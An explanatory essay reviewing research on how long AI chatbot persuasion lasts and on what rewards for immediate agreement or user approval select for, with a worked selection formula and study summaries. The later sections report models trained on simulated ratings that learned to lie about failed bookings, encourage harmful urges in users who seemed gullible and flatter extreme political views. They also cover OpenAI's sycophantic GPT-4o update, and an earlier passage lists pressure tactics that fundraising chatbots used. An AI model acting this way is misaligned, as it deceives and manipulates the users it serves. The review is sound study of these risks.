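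Of the 400 participants, 346 completed the questionnaire again after 14 days. On a seven-point scale, humility had risen 0.187 points more than in the control group, both immediately and two weeks later. Mahjabin and Baten put the retention ratio at 1.02, but the interval around the change between the two measurements means the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.5.

Participants had to produce their own examples, so the method fits the theory that people retain what they work out for themselves. But participants described themselves on the questionnaire. Someone who has just learned that humble people welcome disagreement knows how a humble person would answer, and may remember that two weeks later without being any more willing to change her mind.

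### Kidney sales after 18 weeks

In a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, *Durable attitude change using active processing*, Sheen (2025) measured the same people more often than the other studies did. Americans recruited online used a nine-point scale to rate the idea of letting people buy and sell kidneys. Most then argued about it with GPT-3.5 for about four minutes, while a control group wrote a paragraph explaining their own view. Sheen chose the topic partly because many economists support such markets and most of the public does not.

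| Time since the conversation | People who answered | Difference from control (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 632 | 0.42 |
| One week | 499 | 0.26 |
| Seven weeks | 449 | 0.14 (not significant) |
| Eighteen weeks | 350 | 0.13 (not significant) |

People who had talked to the chatbot still rated kidney markets higher at 18 weeks than at the start, and Sheen concludes from this that the attitude change persisted. But the difference from the control group, which is the better test, was not significant.

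The share of the effect that lasted depends on the unit. In standard deviations, it was about a third. In points on the scale, people who had talked to the chatbot rose by 0.56 immediately and were 0.36 ahead of the control group 18 weeks later, which would be nearly two-thirds. The two shares differ partly because people's answers varied more by then, so the same number of points was a smaller fraction of a standard deviation. The interval around 0.36 runs from about −0.1 to 0.9, so the experiment is compatible with both complete loss and no loss.

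The chatbot used four styles of argument, and the thesis reports that only stories still had an effect at seven weeks. When Sheen compared ratings with the starting point, the change for stories was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and the change for arguments about the general good just missed significance (p = 0.08). A test comparing the styles with one another found no evidence that they differed (p = 0.77), so the thesis adds little to the evidence from deep canvassing that stories make persuasion last.

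### Why the estimates differ

| Subject | Delay | Effect right after | Effect at follow-up | People at start and follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual humility (Mahjabin and Baten) | 14 days | 0.19 on a 7-point scale | 0.19 | 400; 346 |
| Leniency about wrongdoing (Teng and colleagues) | 14–16 days | 0.47 on a 9-point scale | 0.47 | 53; 47 |
| US presidential candidates (Lin and colleagues) | Over a month | 3.0 on a 100-point scale | About 0.8, not significant | 2,306; about 1,940 |
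| Conspiracy theories (Costello and colleagues) | 2 months | Belief about 20% lower | Reported as undiminished | 748 at start |
| Kidney markets (Sheen) | 18 weeks | 0.56 on a 9-point scale | 0.36, not significant | 632; 350 |
| Donations, AI's lead over canvassers (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 4.5 months | 14.7p of £1 | 1.4p, not significant | 2,888 at start |
| British policies, AI (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 5–10 months | 12.9 on a 100-point scale | 1.9 | 4,055; 2,782 |

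The delay before follow-up accounts for part of the spread in results. The two studies that found no loss, with ratios near 100%, waited only two weeks, and the large study with the lowest ratio for opinions waited longest. The best comparison for that study is an earlier experiment by Hackenburg and others, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), which also used British political issues and found that 36 to 42% of the effect remained after a month. If the effect kept shrinking by 60% a month, only 1% would remain after five months. The later study found 14% after five to ten months, so most of the loss probably comes early and what survives the first month or two fades more slowly. Sheen's figures show the same pattern.

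At that rate of loss, about 65% would remain after two weeks, which is within the humility study's margin of error. The study's ratio of 1.02 may therefore be weak evidence about humility in particular. Delay can't explain the conspiracy result, though, because most of the effect on political issues was gone after one month.

How long persuasion lasts may depend on what the argument is about. A conspiracy belief is a claim about facts, and it often depends on a few pieces of supposed evidence. If someone thinks the moon landings were faked because the flag seemed to wave, and then learns that a rod was holding it out, she permanently loses that reason for her belief. An opinion about taxes depends on values and on many different facts, so one conversation can answer only a few of a person's reasons and leaves the others in place.

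We can't yet conclude that AI persuasion lasts because it is true. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) instructed models to argue for or against conspiracy theories that 3,996 Americans were unsure about. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. A correction afterwards reversed the increase, but someone misled by a chatbot at home may never receive one. Nobody yet knows whether an uncorrected false belief would last as long as the effects of debunking did. The changes in moral judgement also lasted two weeks without any decisive evidence to support them, so evidence can't be the only thing that makes a change last.

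The arguments people hear after the conversation could matter as much. Voters in the autumn of 2024 heard arguments about both candidates every day, while few people encounter new arguments about a decades-old conspiracy. If competing messages were weakening the effect, it should have faded more among people who followed the news closely, but Lin and colleagues found no clear evidence of this. People who could recall something of the conversation did not keep significantly more of the change either, although that estimate was imprecise. In a second experiment by Sheen, people who remembered the conversation vividly had changed their attitudes more, but being persuaded by a conversation may also make it more memorable.

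The strength of people's prior opinions does not clearly explain the results either. Most people have never thought much about kidney markets, so the chatbot had little to overcome, but the new opinion also had little to support it. Conspiracy believers held firm views, and the change in their beliefs lasted. Models can also reduce belief in theories that are only days old. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested this on 789 Americans just after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Trump. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, describes the approach as a way to reach people before such beliefs become entrenched. Comparing old and new theories after the same delay would separate the effect of a belief's age from that of its subject.

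A follow-up measures only the people who return, which in these studies was between 55% and 89% of participants. When Lin and colleagues made the most pessimistic assumption, that the effect had vanished in everyone who didn't return, their estimate fell from 34% to 25%. The same assumption would reduce the AI's later effect on British policy opinions from 1.9 points to about 1.3. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people who had talked to the AI were as likely to return as those who had talked to humans, and the AI's lead remained when they allowed for different patterns of dropout. Sheen's study lost 45% of its participants, whose missing responses could have changed the result.

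These studies mostly measured the effect of one conversation on each subject. Someone who asks a chatbot about the news every morning might hear a similar argument again long before the effect of the first has faded. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the real influence of persuasive AI may depend on how often people talk to it. Nobody has yet established whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate or whether each conversation is less persuasive than the last.

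## What a reward for agreement selects for

Immediate agreement can be a good reward even if most of a conversation's effect fades. If every tactic lost the same share of its effect, the tactic that produced the most immediate agreement would also produce the most lasting change. Agreement becomes a less reliable reward when the effects of some tactics fade faster than those of others.

### Two ways to ask

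In an invented example, a charity's chatbot tries two tactics, each on 1,000 people who wouldn't support the charity without a conversation. It presses one group for a yes by repeating the request and mentioning a deadline. It explains to the other group what the charity does and asks them what they think.

| | Pressing | Explaining and asking |
|---|---|---|
| People who agree at the end | 60% | 40% |
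| Share of those people who still agree later | 20% | 60% |
| Lasting agreement | 12% | 24% |

If the chatbot earns one point for a yes and nothing for a no, pressing averages 0.6 points and explaining averages 0.4. Suppose it starts by using each tactic half the time, which wins agreement from 50% of people and lasting agreement from 18%. Each update makes pressing a little more common, until the chatbot does almost nothing else. By then 60% of people agree, but only 12% still agree later. The developer would see the score rise throughout training, with no sign that lasting agreement had fallen by a third.

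Pressing produces 1.5 times as much agreement as explaining, so it would still be the better tactic if that agreement were nearly as durable. It does worse here because agreement that follows an explanation is three times as likely to last. When the agreement rates are closer, a much smaller difference in durability can make explaining the better tactic. If pressing produced agreement 42% of the time and explaining 40%, explaining would produce more lasting agreement as long as the agreement it produced was more than 1.05 times as likely to last.

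### The selection formula

A chatbot chooses among far more than two replies, so a developer needs a more general rule. Let A be a reply's average effect on agreement at the end of the conversation. Then A = D + C, where D is the part that remains at a chosen follow-up date and C is the part that does not. C includes both insincere agreement and sincere changes of mind that fade.

When training shifts a chatbot towards replies with a higher A, the average D changes as well. To a linear approximation, the change in D for each unit gained in A is:

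Cov(D, A) / Var(A) = (Var(D) + Cov(D, C)) / (Var(D) + Var(C) + 2 × Cov(D, C))

Var, the variance, measures how much replies differ from one another. Cov, the covariance, is positive when replies that are above average on one quantity tend to be above average on the other. The ratio is the slope of the line of best fit when each reply is plotted with A on the horizontal axis and D on the vertical axis.

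Suppose the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 2 points for D and 4 for C, so replies differ twice as much in their temporary effects as in their lasting ones. The slope then depends on the correlation between D and C.

| Correlation between D and C | Slope | Change in D when A rises by 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.29 | +2.9 |
| 0 | 0.20 | +2.0 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.75 | −0.25 | −2.5 |

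In the last row, the covariance is −0.75 × 2 × 4 = −6, so the slope is (4 − 6) / (4 + 16 − 12) = −0.25.

Rewarding immediate agreement works when the replies that win the most agreement also tend to produce the most lasting change. It wastes effort when the extra agreement is all temporary. It does harm when replies win agreement in ways that produce less lasting change, as pressing does in the charity's test, where each extra point of immediate agreement comes with a loss of 0.6 points of lasting agreement. Even a reward that works can be inefficient. At a slope of 0.2, four-fifths of the gain in immediate agreement disappears.

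Selecting for agreement does harm only if C and D have a fairly strong negative correlation. In this example the correlation must be below −0.5, which is minus the standard deviation of D divided by that of C. If replies differed more in their lasting effects than in their temporary ones, no correlation could be negative enough, and selecting for agreement would always help at least a little.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive the same slope for any score optimised in place of a real goal. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.) They assume that the goal and the discrepancy between goal and score follow normal distributions, and that the goal varies more. Then the goal keeps rising as selection gets stricter, but the correlation between score and goal falls towards zero among the very highest-scoring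 options. A charity could therefore use agreement to weed out poor replies and still be unable to tell which of the highest-scoring ones will have a lasting effect.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the formula for a correlation of zero, where the discrepancy between the predicted and real reward is random noise. If noise were the only problem, the real reward would always rise with the predicted one, only more slowly. In the experiments it sometimes did not, so something other than simple noise must have been involved.

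A straight line is also a poor guide when a few replies have extreme temporary effects. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, the discrepancy between the score and the goal is occasionally enormous, mostly when the goal is low, so selecting the very highest scores drives the goal to its minimum. Agreement can't exceed 100%, so the result doesn't apply exactly to the charity, but something similar could happen. If almost everyone typed "yes" when its chatbot told them this was the only way to close the window, a strict enough search for agreement would select that reply.

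### How researchers score persuasive chatbots

*Ψ-Bench* (2026) lists three ways researchers have measured how persuasive language models are. They train a reward model to score arguments, have another language model play the person being persuaded and report its opinion, or ask human experts to annotate. None of these methods requires contacting a real person later.

In *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (2026), Nozue, Nakano and colleagues at Tohoku University and the company PKSHA Technology tested fundraising chatbots on 300 samples from the *Persuasion for Good* data. GPT-4o played both the fundraiser and the potential donor. After each turn, a smaller model rated the donor's intention ten times on a five-level scale. The conversation ended in success once most of the ten ratings were "Donate", and failed if that didn't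 happen within ten turns.

This definition is stricter than some earlier ones, including one that counted any positive response. But because the conversation stops at the first "Donate", the researchers can't see whether the donor would have changed their mind a minute later. The chatbot also gets up to ten attempts, so if a wavering donor had an independent 10% chance of seeming willing at each one, 65% of such conversations would count as successes.

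The most successful chatbot that Nozue and colleagues tested had a list of 31 tactics with descriptions, including door-in-the-face, scarcity and time pressure. It succeeded in 83% of conversations, compared with 55% for a chatbot with no list. Among simulated people who began as explicit non-donors, success rose from 8% to 50%. They drew partly on the elaboration likelihood model, whose central route they describe as the one that produces durable change. But their success rate counts agreement equally whether or not it lasts, and they also treat needing fewer turns as better. They gave the chatbots instructions rather than training them, although they note that reinforcement learning could use the same tactics.

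In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a persuader on the outcome of simulated conversations about topics such as health care and financial advice. The persuader earned 3 points if the simulated person fully accepted the proposal and 1 point if the person accepted subject to checking one outside fact. It lost 1 point if the person remained undecided and 3 if the person refused. A judge model could add or subtract up to 2 points for the quality of the persuader's strategy.

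The researchers also rewarded progress during the conversation. After each turn, they asked the model playing the person three yes-or-no questions: whether the persuader understood its worries, whether the persuader was persuasive, and whether it now felt more open to the proposal. They read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly from the model and kept the questions out of the conversation. The persuader received extra reward when "yes" became more likely.

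In 120 test scenarios, the trained persuader won full acceptance 52.5% of the time, compared with 35.8% for the best version trained without the three questions. Rejection rates were between 4% and 11% for every system, so the systems differed mainly in how many conversations ended undecided. A conversation could end undecided because the person needed time to think. A real person who took that time might make a more lasting decision, but this scoring counts the delay as a partial failure.

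Liu and colleagues instructed the simulated person to resist more when the persuader is bossy or repeats itself, so clumsy pressure could prevent an acceptance. Pressure that succeeded would carry no penalty, however. None of the three questions was about whether the person felt pressured, although the method allows for such a question.

Other researchers have used money or real people. *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (2024) scored each conversation by how much of $2 the user agreed to donate, and let the user keep the rest. Agreeing therefore cost the user money, but the amounts were noisy and depended on the user's personality, so the researchers also used simulated donors. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) analysed 255 conversations between people and GPT-5, and recorded beliefs before,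 during and after each one. These measurements show how a belief changes within a conversation, but the last was taken at the end, so they don't show whether the change lasts. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) adds a penalty when people agree and then change their minds.

Training against simulated people seems to teach skills that generalize. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a small model trained to persuade one language model also became better at persuading two others. But unless researchers also simulate what happens after the conversation, a simulated person has no chance to forget the arguments or hear the other side.

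### A reward model for political persuasion

The best evidence from real people on selecting for immediate persuasion is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK each rated a political statement, such as that the country should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if living costs rise, by answering three questions on a scale from 0 to 100. They then talked to an AI model for two to ten turns and answered the same questions again. The average persuasive conversation took nine minutes.

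The researchers used 19 models and 707 statements. They randomly assigned each participant a model and one of eight strategies for it to follow, and also randomized whether the model received personal information about the participant. The strategies included giving facts, telling stories, appealing to moral values and deep canvassing, in which the model first drew out the participant's views. Another strategy just told the model to be as persuasive as it could. A control group talked to a model about something non-political, such as cats or dogs.

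Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o as a reward model, using 56,283 conversations from the first experiment. They cut each conversation off at successive turns to get several training examples from it, and trained the model to predict from each partial conversation how persuasive the full one would be. To stop the model from fitting quirks of the data, they also trained it to predict the participant's next message, thumbs-ups and ratings of the conversation.

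In the second and third experiments, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. This method selects among the model's replies without changing the model, so the gain depends on how much the candidates' scores differ. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 12 will on average be about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, which is a small gain when the candidates are nearly alike.

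The table gives the effect on opinion, in points relative to the control group. The two Llama models are from the second experiment and the others from the third.

| Persuading model | Without the reward model | With the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 5.9 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.6 | 8.9 |
| Grok 3 | 9.1 | 9.7 |
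| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 11.8 | 12.7 |

The smallest model gained the most, about 51%, and became roughly as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. The two Llama models gained 2.3 points on average. The commercial models gained 0.6 points on average and showed no detectable gain in the second experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models gave more consistent replies, which left the reward model less variation to select from. The reward model also chose only among replies written under the same strategy, so a reward model that could switch between strategies might have produced larger gains.

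The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning, training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This raised persuasion by only 0.3 points, which was not statistically significant and was much less than the gain from choosing each reply for its predicted effect.

### The loss of accuracy

With the Llama models, the reward model added about one checkable claim per conversation and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Accuracy fell by about one point for each point of persuasion gained. The reward model was trained to predict opinion change, and its score did not penalise false claims. Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations instead raised accuracy by 4.9 points, with little gain in persuasion.

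A search-enabled version of GPT-4o fact-checked each claim and counted it as accurate if it scored above 50 out of 100. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages, which is good enough to compare averages. The commercial models' accuracy did not change detectably under the reward model.

Other ways of increasing persuasion reduced accuracy more. Of the eight strategies, telling a model to argue with facts had the largest effect, making it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed that instruction, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower.

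False claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. The researchers told one Llama model to make up evidence whenever this would persuade better than the truth. It made more inaccurate claims than a model told to use real facts, but was no more persuasive. Across the experiments, conditions with more false claims were not more persuasive once the researchers allowed for the total number of claims. The UK AI Security Institute, which helped run the study, offers a possible explanation in *How do AI models persuade?*: as a model makes more claims, it may run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker ones.

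The selection formula applies here if accuracy replaces D. A reward for agreement raises or lowers anything else that varies with agreement across replies, whether or not the developer measures it. Hackenburg and colleagues found the loss of accuracy by checking 466,769 claims. Finding a loss of durability would have required contacting the participants again.

### What the one-month follow-up covered

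The researchers contacted some participants after a month, but only from the first experiment, before the reward model existed. The follow-up analysis covered people who had talked to GPT-4o with no extra training for persuasion, or had read a persuasive message of about 200 words that it wrote. The analysis therefore can't show whether the reward model's extra 2.3 points lasted. If those points faded at the same rate as the rest of the effect, roughly 0.9 would have remained after a month, but they could also have vanished or faded more slowly.

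| What participants received | Effect right after | Effect a month later | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, ten political issues | 8.8 | 3.2 | 36% |
| Written message, same ten issues | 6.1 | 3.0 | 50% |
| Conversation, wider set of issues | 9.0 | 3.8 | 42% |

The first two rows give rare evidence of what happens to an advantage that an immediate score would reward. The conversation led the written message by 2.75 points immediately after and by 0.17 points a month later, a statistically significant drop. A developer choosing between the two by opinions measured right afterwards would have picked the conversation, even though nearly all of its advantage was temporary.

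In the formula, the slope for this pair is about 0.06 (0.17 divided by 2.75), close to pure wasted effort. This is only one comparison, and its estimate of the later lead is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1.6 to 2.0 points. The conversation may have kept a useful lead or fallen behind. A conversation and a short message also differ far more than two replies from the same chatbot would, so the slope for replies from one chatbot could be quite different.

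### The case for immediate rewards

A developer who scores conversations when they end can collect thousands of scores in a day. Waiting for a follow-up takes months, costs more and loses participants, and the developer may have replaced the model before the results arrive. There would be little reason to wait if tactics ranked in the same order at the follow-up as at the end of the conversation.

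Suppose every tactic retained 40% of its effect. D and C would then be perfectly correlated, and each extra point of agreement would bring 0.4 points of lasting change. The later measurement would produce the same ranking with more noise. A difference of 2 points at the end of the conversation would shrink to 0.8 at the follow-up, and detecting it would take about six times as many people, even if nobody dropped out. In this case, an immediate reward would select for lasting change better than a delayed one.

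The reward can help even when retention is unequal. Replies with new and relevant facts might produce both more immediate agreement and more lasting change, which would make the correlation between D and C positive. Some rankings do persist over time. For example, AI was still ahead of human persuaders months later, though by much less.

Selecting for agreement favors lasting persuasion if tactics with larger immediate effects also tend to have larger later effects. To find out, a developer would have to assign tactics at random and measure each one's effect, relative to a control group, right after the conversation and again at follow-up.

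Lin and colleagues found that people whose opinions moved furthest during a conversation about a presidential candidate were also further from their starting point a month later. This correlation could hold among the people exposed to each tactic even if the tactic with the largest immediate effect had the smallest lasting effect.

Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment comes close to having the right data, because it randomly assigned strategies and included a follow-up. But the published one-month results compare conversations with written messages and do not separate the eight strategies. Right after the conversation, averaged over all three experiments, the model that led with facts was 2.3 points more persuasive than one with no particular strategy, while deep canvassing was 1.5 points less persuasive. When people did the canvassing, some of its effects lasted for months. The AI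 version may not work the same way, but a developer who selected on immediate opinion would discard it without learning whether its effects last.

Even a full analysis of those eight strategies might not settle the matter. The best and worst were 3.8 points apart at first, and would be only 1.5 points apart a month later if both kept 40% of their effect. With gaps that small, the method of calculation also matters. If a developer computes C by subtracting an estimate of D from A, any chance error that makes D too high also makes C too low, so C and D will look negatively correlated even when they are not. Comparing A directly with D avoids this. The developer should also estimate A and D from different participants, so that one unusually receptive group can't raise both.

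## What a reward for user approval selects for

In most conversations, the user wants help with something like a rash, a cover letter or a quarrel, and the chatbot isn't asking her for anything. The developer learns how the conversation went from an approval rating, such as a thumbs-up. Approval is the user's judgement of the chatbot, which is different from agreeing to a request. Someone asked to donate can refuse and still enjoy the chat, or donate and resent the pressure.

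A rating is most informative when the user can check the result immediately. A user who pastes a spreadsheet formula into a cell and sees an error has good grounds for a thumbs-down. Advice usually takes longer to test. Suppose a man asks how to get back the money his brother borrowed. The chatbot tells him he is right to be angry and drafts a harsh message. He presses thumbs-up and sends the message that evening. His brother then stops speaking to him, but the rating reflects only how the advice looked before he acted on it.

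Training on ratings improves later outcomes only if the replies that users rate highly also tend to lead to better outcomes. This follows from the same selection formula as for agreement.

### Training on simulated ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of how rewarding user approval can go wrong. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their tests. The model talked to simulated users, played by other language models, who rated it thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers retrained it on those ratings and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

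| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants support for a harmful urge, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking | Asks for a ticket, but cannot see that the booking tool has failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks and recommend it |
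| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The researchers found the same problem in Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. The booking setting shows most clearly why the timing of a rating matters. A user who is falsely told that her flight is booked has good reason to press thumbs-up, and she might not learn that the claim is false until she reaches the airport.

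At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies, which is unrealistic for therapy, so the researchers reduced the share in that setting to as little as 2%. They gave these users backgrounds that implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and gave the other users backgrounds that implied they were independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour among the 2% and continued to give everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even when the backgrounds did not describe anyone as gullible.

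Even when most users prefer sound advice, a reward for user approval can teach a model to encourage the few who don't. Suppose that, out of 100 users, 98 like only sound advice and two like only encouragement. Each user adds a point for a reply she likes and subtracts one for a reply she dislikes. Giving everyone sound advice scores 96 points, and encouraging everyone scores -96. A model that can tell the users apart scores 100 by encouraging only the two. That is just four points more than giving everyone sound advice, so a developer who watched the average rating would hardly notice.

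Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. The first, mixing standard safety-training examples into every round, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the models' scores on tests of toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), so a developer relying on those tests could have concluded that the problem was solved.

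The second safeguard was a filter. Before training, another model removed the conversations it judged harmful. This often helped, but no version of the filter was clearly the best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model then learned to ask users whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. That kind of reply is harder to filter because it is sometimes good advice.

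All of these ratings came from simulated users, and the researchers' instructions made some of them like harmful replies. The experiment therefore shows how training responds to such ratings, but it doesn't measure how often real people give them. The researchers call the advice setting unrealistic because its simulated users had a good experience after taking the harmful action and could then rate the chatbot more highly.

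Williams and colleagues reply that their result requires only a small minority of users to give such ratings. They add that repeatedly deploying these models to real people would be costly and perhaps unethical. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on real evaluators' judgements taught models to convince people that wrong answers were right. This defends the mechanism well, but a commercial developer combines ratings with other rewards and checks, which might prevent the worst behaviour.

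### Hearts from real users

Meta's researchers have since trained a model on real users' reactions (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). They used the heart emoji that people can attach to replies from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of replies receive one. They trained a reward model to predict hearts from a million examples, then trained three versions of a larger Llama model that differed only in how much weight this prediction had alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, they randomly assigned users to one of the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

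| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score came from a separate reward model trained on expert annotators' choices. Safety scores also fell slightly. The 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies.

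The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them, and the one with the higher weight on hearts sometimes answered unclear messages with repeated goodbyes. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so replies containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to receive one. The reward model learned this association, though saying goodbye doesn't make a chat pleasant.

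The goodbyes can explain little of the increase in hearts. With the highest weight, about 2,080 more replies per 100,000 contained "bye". If each had a 0.2% chance of a heart instead of 0.1%, they would account for about two of the 28 extra hearts. The change in tone more likely explains the rest.

These effects are much milder than those in the simulations, perhaps because the model also had rewards for helpfulness and safety. But Han and colleagues found them partly by reading examples, and someone reading typical replies could easily miss behaviour aimed at 2% of users.

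The researchers chose hearts partly because users who give them are more likely to keep using the chatbot. Users who marked a 10-percentage-point larger share of replies with a heart on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. But someone who already likes the chatbot may both leave more hearts and come back more often, so the correlation doesn't show that a model trained to win hearts will keep more of its users, let alone help them.

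A second team at Meta relied less on reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's development of models for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team found users' reactions noisy even after extensive filtering, so they based their main reward on the preferences of trained annotators. They selected training examples using predictions of whether the user would give a thumbs-up and whether the user would write again within ten minutes.

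Seven of the eight versions they released increased engagement in week-long tests. But engagement can also rise when users object, as it did after the companion apps' manipulative goodbyes.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it the following Monday. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

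The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The company says user ratings can favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift.

This is a more limited claim than saying the ratings caused the problem. OpenAI called it an early assessment and included no comparison with a version trained without the new reward. The company still considers ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

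The tests before release shared a weakness with the reward. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users and compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired replies, and patterns of use. A model trained partly to win thumbs-up should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its advice is good. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no sycophancy test in its release process and decided to trust the users' response. It later promised to add such a test and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good.

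In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when people come to regret advice, as the man who lost touch with his brother might, but not when someone remains satisfied with a false belief.

### How users rated conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, provide evidence on both regret and continued satisfaction. They analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They used a language model to look for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Claude might distort a user's beliefs by confirming that his relatives were spying on him. It might distort his value judgements if he lets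 it decide who is right or wrong, and his actions if he lets it make a personal decision or sends a message it wrote for him.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had already happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in each group with the share across all rated conversations.

| What the conversation affected | Ratings where distortion was possible | Ratings where it had visibly happened |
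|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

One would expect this pattern if people approve of advice until they see its results. A man might like a chatbot's draft of an angry message, then dislike the chatbot once he has sent it. But the analysis didn't follow the same people from one stage to the next, and the definitions explain part of the contrast, because the researchers often identified distorted values and actions from expressions of regret. Someone who has just written "it wasn't me" about a message he sent is unlikely to press thumbs-up. Users who regretted a message but never told Claude don't appear in that group.

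The definition also affects the result for beliefs, in the opposite direction. Some users in this group thanked Claude or told it that it had opened their eyes, and they were probably satisfied. The result still shows a problem with ratings, because people who don't know that a belief is false have no reason to rate the chatbot lower for it. Collecting the rating later won't help unless they find out.

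Severe cases were rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, about one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs. Signs of actual distortion appeared in 0.048% of conversations for beliefs, 0.018% for actions, and none for value judgements. The low ratings for distorted value judgements therefore come only from the rated conversations, which may include more problems than usual. Personal topics carried more risk, with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle having moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion.

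The ratings can't show that users preferred Claude's distorting replies to better ones. Users chose whether to rate, each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a reply that disagreed with them. Users who look for validation may also give higher ratings in general. The researchers found similar patterns across topics, so the subject of the conversation is unlikely to explain the result.

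Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that had learned to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out replies that would distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then had the reward model choose the best reply from larger and larger sets. The share of distorting replies among its choices should have risen with the size of the set if the model favoured them, or fallen if it penalised them, but it changed little.

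The reward model did not reproduce the pattern in users' ratings, but selecting replies with it would not have corrected the problem either. The prompts were artificial, and the model that graded the replies sometimes treated identical advice differently because one reply added a phrase such as "you know best". The experiment is therefore better evidence against a large effect than against a small one.

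### Feeling better now and being better off later

Randomised trials avoid some of these problems, and they can measure both how a conversation feels and its later effects. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, asked 2,028 UK adults to talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activations to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship. The warmer versions joked, expressed emotions and showed a personal interest in the user, while the colder ones stayed formal.

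In the first conversation, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to 4 points. The warmer versions also improved people's mood by about 2.5 points more per conversation, though this benefit shrank over the month.

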